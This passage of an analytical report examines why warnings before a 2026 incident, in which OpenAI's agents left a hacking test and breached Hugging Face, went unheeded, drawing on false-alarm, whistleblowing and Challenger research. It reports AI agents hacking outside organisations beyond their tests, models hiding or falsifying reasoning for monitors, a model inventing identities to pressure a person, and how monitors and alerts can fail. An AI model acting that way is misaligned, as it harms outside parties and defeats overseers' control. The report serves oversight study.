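Later researchers asked people directly and got less consistent results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the person would take protective action. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were, which may be why the false ones did little harm. But *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with higher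 false-alarm ratios.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment on whether false alarms make people less likely to follow warnings. Participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. When they were also told the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. An AI developer could similarly show, with each alert, what share of past alerts of that type turned out to be real.

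These studies may understate the effect on engineers. A resident can easily miss that a tornado warning was false, but an engineer who investigates a false alert at night will know it was false and remember it.

OpenAI's record does not fit a simple false-alarm effect, in which responders ignore alarms because earlier ones were false. Its responders investigated the alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and on 27 June they went wrong after establishing that the activity was real. Earlier false alarms could have made them more likely to judge real activity harmless, but OpenAI has not published how many alerts its tools produced or how many were false.

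### Near misses

The lack of obvious damage may have been more misleading than any false alarm. A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but did not, at least partly because of luck. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people tend to treat such events as successes. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a space mission that had gone smoothly, failed, or escaped disaster by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every case, but ratings after a lucky escape were about as high as after a smooth mission and higher than after a failure.

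*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes another experiment, in which participants controlled a rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three quarters of those who also knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to keep driving, compared with 13% of the rest. The people who drove on were more comfortable with the 40% risk, though they did not dispute the figure.

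A lucky escape is sometimes a good reason to feel safer. The participants knew the risk, so the earlier storms should have made little difference to them, but a developer that does not know the risk can learn something from an uneventful month. Suppose its staff think the monthly chance of serious harm is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, an average of 27.5%. After a month without harm, the average should fall to about 20%, which is meaningfully lower but hardly low enough to treat the activity as safe.

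The finding could explain why OpenAI let the agents' activity continue from late May to the end of June. Agents had been getting online for a month without causing any damage that anyone at the company had noticed. But the more persistent model began training on 11 June, and the quiet weeks before then were poor evidence of what it would do. This explanation will remain a guess unless OpenAI publishes what its staff were thinking.

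The tendency to treat near misses as successes explains the decision to resume testing on 7 July less well. By then OpenAI had lost the use of an important service and found that an unauthorised user controlled it, and its staff treated this as a failure. Their mistake was to define the failure too narrowly, as a flaw in a piece of software.

### Advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) studied how people weigh someone else's opinion against their own. Participants answered factual questions with a number, saw another person's answer, and could then revise theirs. They gave their own opinion more weight than the advice. In experiments of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the adviser's answer, so someone who dates an event to 1900 and hears 1950 would settle on 1915. If both people are equally knowledgeable, averaging their answers,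 to get 1925, would usually be more accurate.

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people discount advice partly because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Elazar's loss of influence in 1973 is an example.

An average of 30% can result from very different behaviour. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people often choose either their own opinion or the adviser's instead of combining the two. In an organisation, this would mean that some warnings change a manager's mind completely while others have no effect, even though the manager seems moderately open to advice on average.

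Research on underweighted advice fits OpenAI's record least well. The clearest advice in that record came from the on-call staff, who said on 27 June that the test could continue, and it did. OpenAI would have done better to give that advice less weight. There is no public evidence that anyone advised stopping in late May. The research may be more relevant to the employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring, whose advice the company did not follow.

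The participants in these experiments all saw the forecast, the near miss or the other person's answer, so the researchers could measure how much they discounted it. The experiments don't cover warnings that never reach the decision-maker. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp, and may never have heard, what two groups of colleagues had seen. If they never heard it, trusting those colleagues more would not have helped.

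### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's immediate response was much more drastic than anything it had done about the earlier signals. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym, the hacking test. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It also paused training of other models for two weeks and put a longer hold on its largest planned run, as described earlier. OpenAI says the work on safeguards involved significant cost and delays to its research.

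The shutdowns are weak evidence of how OpenAI handles warnings it doubts, because by then it had found signs of its agents' activity in another company's systems. Its new rules for alerts are more relevant, since they are meant for cases when staff are still unsure.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI aims for the monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those paged can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

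Several of the changes correspond to specific failures before the breach. OpenAI is writing a procedure for passing on misbehaviour that employees notice themselves, which the team in late May seems to have lacked. It is also listing behaviours that staff must report to their superiors, including unauthorised coordination between agents, so that responders like those of 27 June would no longer have to judge whether a message board matters. It plans to specify who can pause work and who can approve restarting it, which is relevant to the decision of 7 July.

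The 30-minute rule for severe alerts would probably have helped on 19 July. If the 30 minutes had started at the first alert, a pause would have been due at 12.33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule's likely effect on 27 June is less clear. The responders knew that the activity was real, so in one sense they could not have shown that the alert was a false positive. But someone who thinks that the activity is a normal part of a hacking test could easily call it one. A port sweep also might not have counted as a severe alert. The rule needs a definition of "false positive" that distinguishes activity that did not happen from activity that happened but was harmless.

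OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably a best case, because the company used what it had learned about the incident to improve its monitoring techniques for the retrospective review. A tool tuned to a past attack may do less well on a new one, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run. The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

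Wider monitoring will also bring more false alarms. If the monitors checked 100,000 runs and wrongly raised a severe alert in one of every 1,000, staff would have to handle 100 false alerts. At 30 minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, which a company of OpenAI's size can manage. The greater danger is that people who have cleared 99 false alerts will clear the hundredth too quickly. Asking for conclusive proof is a reasonable defence against this, as long as someone other than the tired responder sometimes checks the proof.

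### Searches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says that Anthropic discovered the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The models had been told that a secret was hidden on another machine in a fictional network, and they searched for it on real machines.

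A spot check would almost certainly have missed these incidents. If each of the three was confined to a single run, there was one for every 47,000 runs, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic had to search nearly all the runs, which a developer would do only if it had reason to think there was something to find.

OpenAI's announcement may have been the reason. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the incident "sparked" the admissions from Anthropic and Meta. The timing makes this plausible for Anthropic, but it does not show when the company began its review or what it would have done without the announcement. The announcement could also have influenced the decision to go public more than the review itself, by making it easier to admit something that a competitor had just admitted.

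The evidence of a link between Anthropic and Meta is better. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had got onto the internet and hacked another company during a test conducted by Irregular, a security start-up. According to the Associated Press, an Irregular spokesperson said that the episode involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Because the two companies shared a contractor, one company's discovery was directly relevant to the other's tests. The two cases are also not independent evidence of how often such accidents happen, since one faulty set-up contributed to both.

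Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. It is unclear whether Google had already found the incidents and, if so, whether Anthropic's or Meta's announcement had led it to look. A developer can search its records promptly and keep the results to itself for months, so the date of an announcement does not reliably indicate when the company took a warning seriously.

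Anthropic kept looking for incidents, and in October it disclosed that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The model was supposed to be inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The tip went no further because the site marked it as spam. Two weeks later Anthropic reported that during a test by AISI over the summer, its Mythos 5 model had created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software. The company found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people.

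OpenAI's continuing review has also identified more signals that came before the Hugging Face breach. In September the company confirmed that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a compromise. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a health statistics portal on 18 June. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government site on 28 May and 9 June. It could not confidently attribute these to OpenAI's agents, but the behaviour resembled other activity it had linked to them. If OpenAI's agents were responsible, they were already trying to break into other organisations' systems within days of when the team at OpenAI first noticed that they could get online.

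## Warnings from employees and outside researchers

In 2026, OpenAI received warnings from people as well as from its monitoring tools. Employees complained about how the company tested its models, and outside researchers broke into its systems to show that they could. Unlike an automated alarm, a person can explain what they saw and answer questions about it, but may also have a grudge or something to gain.

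### Why recipients doubt complaints

A warning can be true even if the person giving it has an ulterior motive. An employee who complains may be trying to get back at a manager, and a researcher who reports a security flaw may want a reward. The man who repeatedly and correctly told American regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was a fraud worked for a rival firm.

Recipients also doubt how much the source knows. An employee usually knows one team's work and may not realise that another team has already fixed the problem. If the complaint is anonymous, the recipient may be unable to ask further questions or check the source's record, which would mean a grade of F for the source under the Admiralty code. Few complainants can prove what they say, because the evidence is in company systems that they cannot search or are not allowed to copy.

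A company can also create a grievance by punishing the person who complained. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems. According to Fortune (2024), the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, to write to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him a year later. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that he said the company had fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason.

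Aschenbrenner wrote his memo before he was dismissed, so anger about the dismissal cannot explain it. A recipient who suspects that a warning is motivated by a grudge should therefore find out when the source first raised the concern.

### Studies of how managers judge complaints

*Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (2011) describes an experiment in which 83 audit committee members, who oversee companies' accounts, judged an allegation that senior executives had committed fraud. They reportedly found the allegation less credible when it was anonymous, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it.

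The journal retracted the paper in 2015. Hunton and Rose (2015), in *Retraction*, explain that James Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence that they were valid. His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reports that his retractions had reached 32. The experiment's figures are therefore useless, although Hunton's record does not show that the opposite of its findings is true.

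Two other studies had similar results. In *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) gave reports of false accounting to 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit, who found the anonymous ones significantly less credible. Jacob Rose also co-wrote the Hunton paper, but Hunton was not an author of this one. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) reports an online experiment in which investigators also considered anonymous whistleblowers less credible.

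The heads of internal audit were also more sceptical of reports that the culprit had exploited serious weaknesses in controls that auditors had already examined. They may have been protecting themselves, since such reports implied that auditors had missed something. But their doubt could also have been reasonable, because an earlier audit is some evidence that the controls were sound. Either way, an AI developer should be wary of letting a safety team decide whether a complaint about its own monitoring is credible.

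A company can reasonably give anonymous complaints less credence and still want to receive them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a company's 1,000 projects are dangerous:

| | Dangerous projects reported | Safe projects reported | Chance that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must give their names | 4 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 44% |
| Staff can stay anonymous | 12 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 29% |

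Anonymous reports are less likely to be right than named ones, but the company learns of about three times as many dangers when it accepts them. For both kinds of report, the chance of being right is far above the 3% threshold for an investigation in the earlier example.

Company records give some support to encouraging internal complaints. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, they found that when a company's use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1% less in settlements.

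*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) concludes that a large number of reports may mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early, rather than that the company has more of them. The correlation between more reports and fewer lawsuits does not establish that the reports prevented any lawsuits, because managers who welcome complaints may also run their companies better in other ways. Lawsuits are also common enough to count, unlike the disasters that worry AI researchers.

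In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues examined over two million reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand accounts than firsthand ones. This may be because a firsthand reporter is often a party to the dispute, while a colleague who passes the story on has less to gain. It may also be that people pass on only the more serious stories, in which case the managers may have been judging the content well.

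### The Challenger launch

Competent engineers with access to decision-makers can still fail to persuade anyone if they cannot prove their case. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal properly. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

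The engineers had limited data. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on the 53°F flight, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. After NASA managers challenged the engineers' recommendation, Thiokol's managers paused the conference call to confer, and one told the head of engineering to think like a manager. They then approved the launch. A joint leaked the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when a contractor would normally have to show that it was safe.

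The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch did not knowingly break safety rules. Engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage for years and repeatedly judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made further damage seem normal, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. NASA also expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, but on the evening before the launch the Thiokol engineers were relying partly on soot they had seen and on their own judgement.

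The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, put more weight on commercial pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

If Vaughan's account is right, a clear graph might have persuaded the managers, but if the Commission's is right, they were anxious to please NASA and might have explained it away. The data for such a graph existed. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damage. If they had included the undamaged ones, they could have shown that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

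*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used only data from before the Challenger accident to estimate the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more at 31°F and 2% or more at 60°F. If the true probabilities were 13% and 2%, waiting for 60°F weather would have reduced the danger by 11 percentage points. The wait would have been worthwhile if losing a shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay. The statisticians knew in hindsight which part had failed, but the engineers had named the same part the night before the launch.

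George Hardy, a senior NASA official, said that he was appalled by the Thiokol engineers' advice not to launch but would not launch against it. If Thiokol had held to its recommendation, NASA would have acted on a warning it distrusted. But NASA's doubts led Thiokol to withdraw the warning.

The evidence was too thin to prove the launch safe or unsafe, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. An AI developer also has to choose which side must prove its case when nobody has tested a model adequately.

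### Complaints from OpenAI's staff

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had less power than Thiokol's engineers, because the tests did not need their approval. According to a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, carried by DT Next, the employees said staff had been raising concerns about model testing for months. Some had also asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly.

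This history is further evidence that deadlines explain the executives' reply better than distrust does. If the executives had merely doubted two colleagues they considered alarmist, they would probably have treated other people's concerns differently, whereas a company in a hurry would put off all of them. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security gave the Times a similar account of a laboratory that had grown very quickly and put beating competitors ahead of securing its systems.

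OpenAI replied that it had internal channels for reporting safety concerns, had slowed some AI development, and recognised a need to improve its security faster. Some readers may distrust the Times as well, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But its reporters saw the messages, and OpenAI did not deny in its published reply that executives sent them.

The account still comes mainly from people who lost an argument inside the company. They would be less likely to mention concerns that executives dealt with promptly, and outsiders cannot tell how many there were. A log of every complaint and the company's response would show how often that happened.

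### Outside researchers

Outside security researchers can sometimes prove a warning by demonstrating the flaw. On 25 July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used an Anthropic model to help break into OpenAI's internal code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, they submitted a harmless proposed change as evidence that they had got in, then reported the flaws.

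OpenAI's first reaction was hostile. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, told the Times that the company seemed angry with them. Stuckey later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI reportedly fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours and paid the researchers $6,500, so it acted on the warning quickly even though it resented how they had obtained the proof.

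The rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, may explain some of the resentment. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that the programme covered the flaw in OpenAI's login system but not the online forum through which the researchers first got in. OpenAI therefore paid only for the login flaw. A company has some reason to object when strangers go beyond its rules, because it cannot easily tell them from criminals during a break-in. The timing was also bad, since OpenAI had learned only days earlier that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

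OpenAI was slow to act on a second report. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, told the company about a flaw in ChatGPT. An attacker who had already compromised a device could use the flaw to see the user's entire chat history and interact unseen with their browser sessions. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, said the report sat in the bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. It paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious problem.

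Wardle's experience nearly meets the test for distrust set out earlier, because the same report got a different response once it reached people who knew him. His friends may have believed him more readily than a stranger would have, but it is at least as likely that the bounty programme had a long queue and his friends knew which engineers to ask. A better reputation would have overcome strangers' doubts, but only more staff or better sorting would shorten the queue.

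AI models also create a new difficulty for the people who sort these reports, because a chatbot can invent realistic names and medical details. Text that looks like private data could be a serious leak or fiction. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him other people's private data. He says the programme reopened and validated his submissions and paid him $2,000. Checking whether the people and records exist would help to distinguish a leak from fiction, but OpenAI can do this much more easily than the person who reports the text.

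OpenAI's spokesman told the Times that the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. The 14-hour repair supports his claim, but Wardle's account of a neglected report does not. Neither case shows that the company ignored a flaw because it thought the researchers were wrong.

### What a resignation adds

Most staff who warn about a danger have nothing like Hacktron's proof, but they can show that they are sincere by resigning. This is more convincing than complaining because someone who did not believe the warning would have less reason to give up a job over it. But sincere people can be wrong, and a resignation does not show that they understood the evidence or had seen enough of it.

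Suppose that sincere researchers warn in 40% of dangerous situations and 20% of safe ones, while attention-seekers warn in 30% of both. If a company thinks the two types are equally common, a warning raises the probability of danger from 2% to 2.8%. A resignation that proved the researcher sincere would raise it to 3.9%. That would be enough for an investigation under the earlier thresholds, but still far short of the 10% needed for a pause. (The percentages are again invented.)

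A resignation rarely proves even that the employee believes the warning, because researchers with rare skills can find new jobs easily and a public departure can win them a large audience. A single resignation is also weak evidence of what colleagues think, because a large company will always employ a few people who are unusually worried, and they are the most likely to leave.

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards superhuman AI and gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

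Financial Express reports that Anthropic later put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The company therefore seems to have believed much of what Coxon feared, so distrust of him cannot be the main reason it continued. A company can accept such a danger and still think that stopping alone would do little to reduce it, because its rivals would continue. But this reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and every developer can use it.

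David Robinson left OpenAI the following month after more than three years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

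Robinson's position makes his description of the company credible, but people with the same access disagree about how large the danger is, and whether the company is careful enough depends partly on that. His warning is most useful where someone can check it. For example, an auditor could find out how many independent safeguards would have to fail before a model escaped from a test.

Critics object that warnings of human extinction are unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. This criticism is fair when a warning is only a probability. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, estimates about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will cause everyone to die, and no single outcome could show whether 50% was a better estimate than 10%. But the objection does not apply to the facts behind such estimates, such as whether a developer monitors its tests or how often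 its models go beyond their instructions.

Warnings from other departing employees have varied just as much in how far anyone could check them. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned as he left in February 2026 that "the world is in peril." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving, so a recipient could do little except ask him what he meant.

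When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he complained that products had taken priority over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly never received it. The company's own records could confirm or refute the claim about computing power.

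Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which often made up most of their pay. OpenAI dropped the requirement after Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing employee, refused to sign and the terms became public. While the agreements were in force, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence that the company was safe.

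### The split between researchers and executives

By November 2026, the worries had spread beyond former employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the danger.

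All these sources are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how many had worked with the models or whether several were repeating the same colleague's account. The companies could find out, at least for their own staff, by asking the researchers who ran the tests and reading the logs. Anonymity therefore weakens the warning much more for the public than for the executives.

Some company leaders had already said similar things in public. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development the company's most important publication in a long time. On this evidence, leaders and staff disagree more about how much to give up because of the danger than about whether it is real.

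The companies' replies to Mills support that interpretation. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The Anthropic spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is a good objection to the idea that a developer can respond to such warnings simply by not selling the model, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them.

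IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Whether employees can speak safely depends partly on their legal protections.

### What the law requires

California, the European Union and a proposed American federal law all protect people who reasonably believe a warning, even if they cannot prove it:

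| Law | What the person must reasonably believe | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | That the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act | Large developers, which must send monthly updates to staff who use their internal channel |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | That the information is true and concerns a breach of the rules | Employers with at least 50 workers and national authorities, normally within three months |
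| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | That there is a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Nobody, as far as the danger itself is concerned |

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing staff who warn their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and from using contracts to prevent such warnings. To use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief in the warning. Every quarter, the company must show the reports and its responses to its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. These rules could help with failures like the one at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, when what some staff knew seems not to have reached the leaders who needed it.

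The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

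The EU directive covers more people, including contractors and former employees. Its preamble says that a person's motives should not affect whether they are protected, so an employer cannot defeat a claim by showing that the employee bore a grudge. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so the directive may not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 protects such a warning if the danger is grave enough.

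The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Anonymous complaints are often hard to follow up, but people who use the tool anonymously can still receive updates and answer the office's questions. For the tool's first eight months, however, the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation did not yet apply to people who reported breaches of the AI Act.

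Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would let employees and contractors who suffered retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to court. One of its sponsors, Senator Brian Schatz, responded to the Axios report by calling it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action on AI until the next year.

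It is unclear whether SB 53 would protect the two OpenAI employees if they sent their emails today. The act covers reports to executives, but only from employees who work on the relevant risks. The two would also need reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring created a specific danger on the scale the act describes, which would have been hard to show before any model had broken out. They would have a stronger case if the monitoring fell short of OpenAI's published safety framework, because the act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

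These employee protections would not help Hacktron's researchers. As members of the public, they can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 sets no deadline for a reply.

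## What corroboration adds and what waiting for it costs

A recipient who doubts a warning often wants a second source before doing anything disruptive. A second warning can justify a pause when the first justified only an investigation, provided the two are independent. But the harm may occur while the recipient waits.

### Independence

Two reports are independent if, given the truth of the matter, one does not make the other more likely. For example, a monitor and an engineer are independent if the monitor's alarm does not change the chance that the engineer will also give a warning, both when the model is dangerous and when it is safe. Their warnings will still tend to coincide, but only because both respond to the same facts.

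Two sources can be impartial without being independent, as when two outside laboratories with no stake in the result run the same faulty test. Two tools that a developer built for itself may still be independent of each other if they work differently and read different records.

The likelihood ratios of independent warnings multiply. In the earlier example, a warning from a half-trusted source tripled the odds of danger, raising its probability from 2% to 5.8%. A second, independent source of the same kind triples the odds again, raising the probability to 15.5%.

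Counting cases gives the same answer. In 4,000 imaginary cases, 80 of them dangerous, the first source warns in 1,040, of which 60 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The second source also warns in 45 of those 60 dangerous cases and 245 of those 980 safe ones. Both sources therefore warn in 290 cases, of which 45 are dangerous.

The second warning also raises trust in the first source from 3.8% to 10.3%, because a source that tracks the truth is more likely to be corroborated than one that warns at random. The developer still thinks each source is probably unreliable, but it should pause because 15.5% is above the 10% threshold.

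If the second source checks and gives no warning, the odds of danger fall by a factor of three, and the probability returns to 2%. This applies only if the source could have noticed the danger, so the lack of a warning from a monitor that was switched off doesn't change the odds.

### How apparent corroboration fails

A second report that only repeats the first would have appeared whether or not there was any danger. It leaves the probability of danger at 5.8% and trust in the first source at 3.8%, so it cannot justify the pause. The recipient usually does not know whether one source copied the other. In the example, the second warning does not justify a pause if the chance of copying is above about 27%.

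Sources that share a method can make the same mistake without copying each other. Suppose a developer reruns the test that gave the first warning. A working test would warn again if there were danger, while a broken one might warn at random. In that case, a second warning is some evidence that the test works, but less than a different test would provide. If the broken test gives the same wrong answer every time, a rerun adds nothing. Sharing a contractor can have a similar effect. Anthropic and Meta both found break-ins that involved the same problem in the test environment of their contractor, Irregular.

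A source may also agree because it knows what others expect. Suppose an engineer who hasn't been told about an alarm would read the logs and report an intrusion in 75% of dangerous cases and 25% of safe ones. If she hears about the alarm first, she might report one in 90% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones. She catches more real intrusions, but her agreement is weaker evidence of danger. A developer can avoid this by asking her to review several logs without telling her which one set off the alarm.

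The table shows the chance of danger after two warnings, using these assumptions:

| Where the second warning comes from | Chance of danger |
|---|---|
| An independent source, trusted as much as the first | 15.5% |
| A rerun of the same test, which may be broken | 9.3% |
| An engineer who has heard about the first warning | 8.4% |
| A source with a 50% chance of having copied the first | 7.9% |
| A source that certainly copied the first | 5.8% |

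Only the independent source justifies the pause.

If two independent reviewers cleared a run after the first warning, the chance of danger would fall to 0.7%. If both relied on the same transcript and so reached the same verdict, they would count as one reviewer, and the chance would fall only to 2%. It would stay above 2% if a dangerous model might have rewritten the transcript, because altered records are more likely to produce false reassurance than a false alarm.

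Corroboration can also fail by confirming the wrong thing, as when American intelligence established that buildings Curveball described were real. The recipient of a warning should ask how likely the corroborating evidence would be if the warning were false.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed on 28 July 2026 that developers log incidents like the Hugging Face breach and examine the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

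OpenAI agreed to a narrower one the next day. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. They had seven questions to answer about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and what the agents did to OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

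The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

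The investigators' understanding changed as they got more data. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon received 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Most of those transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

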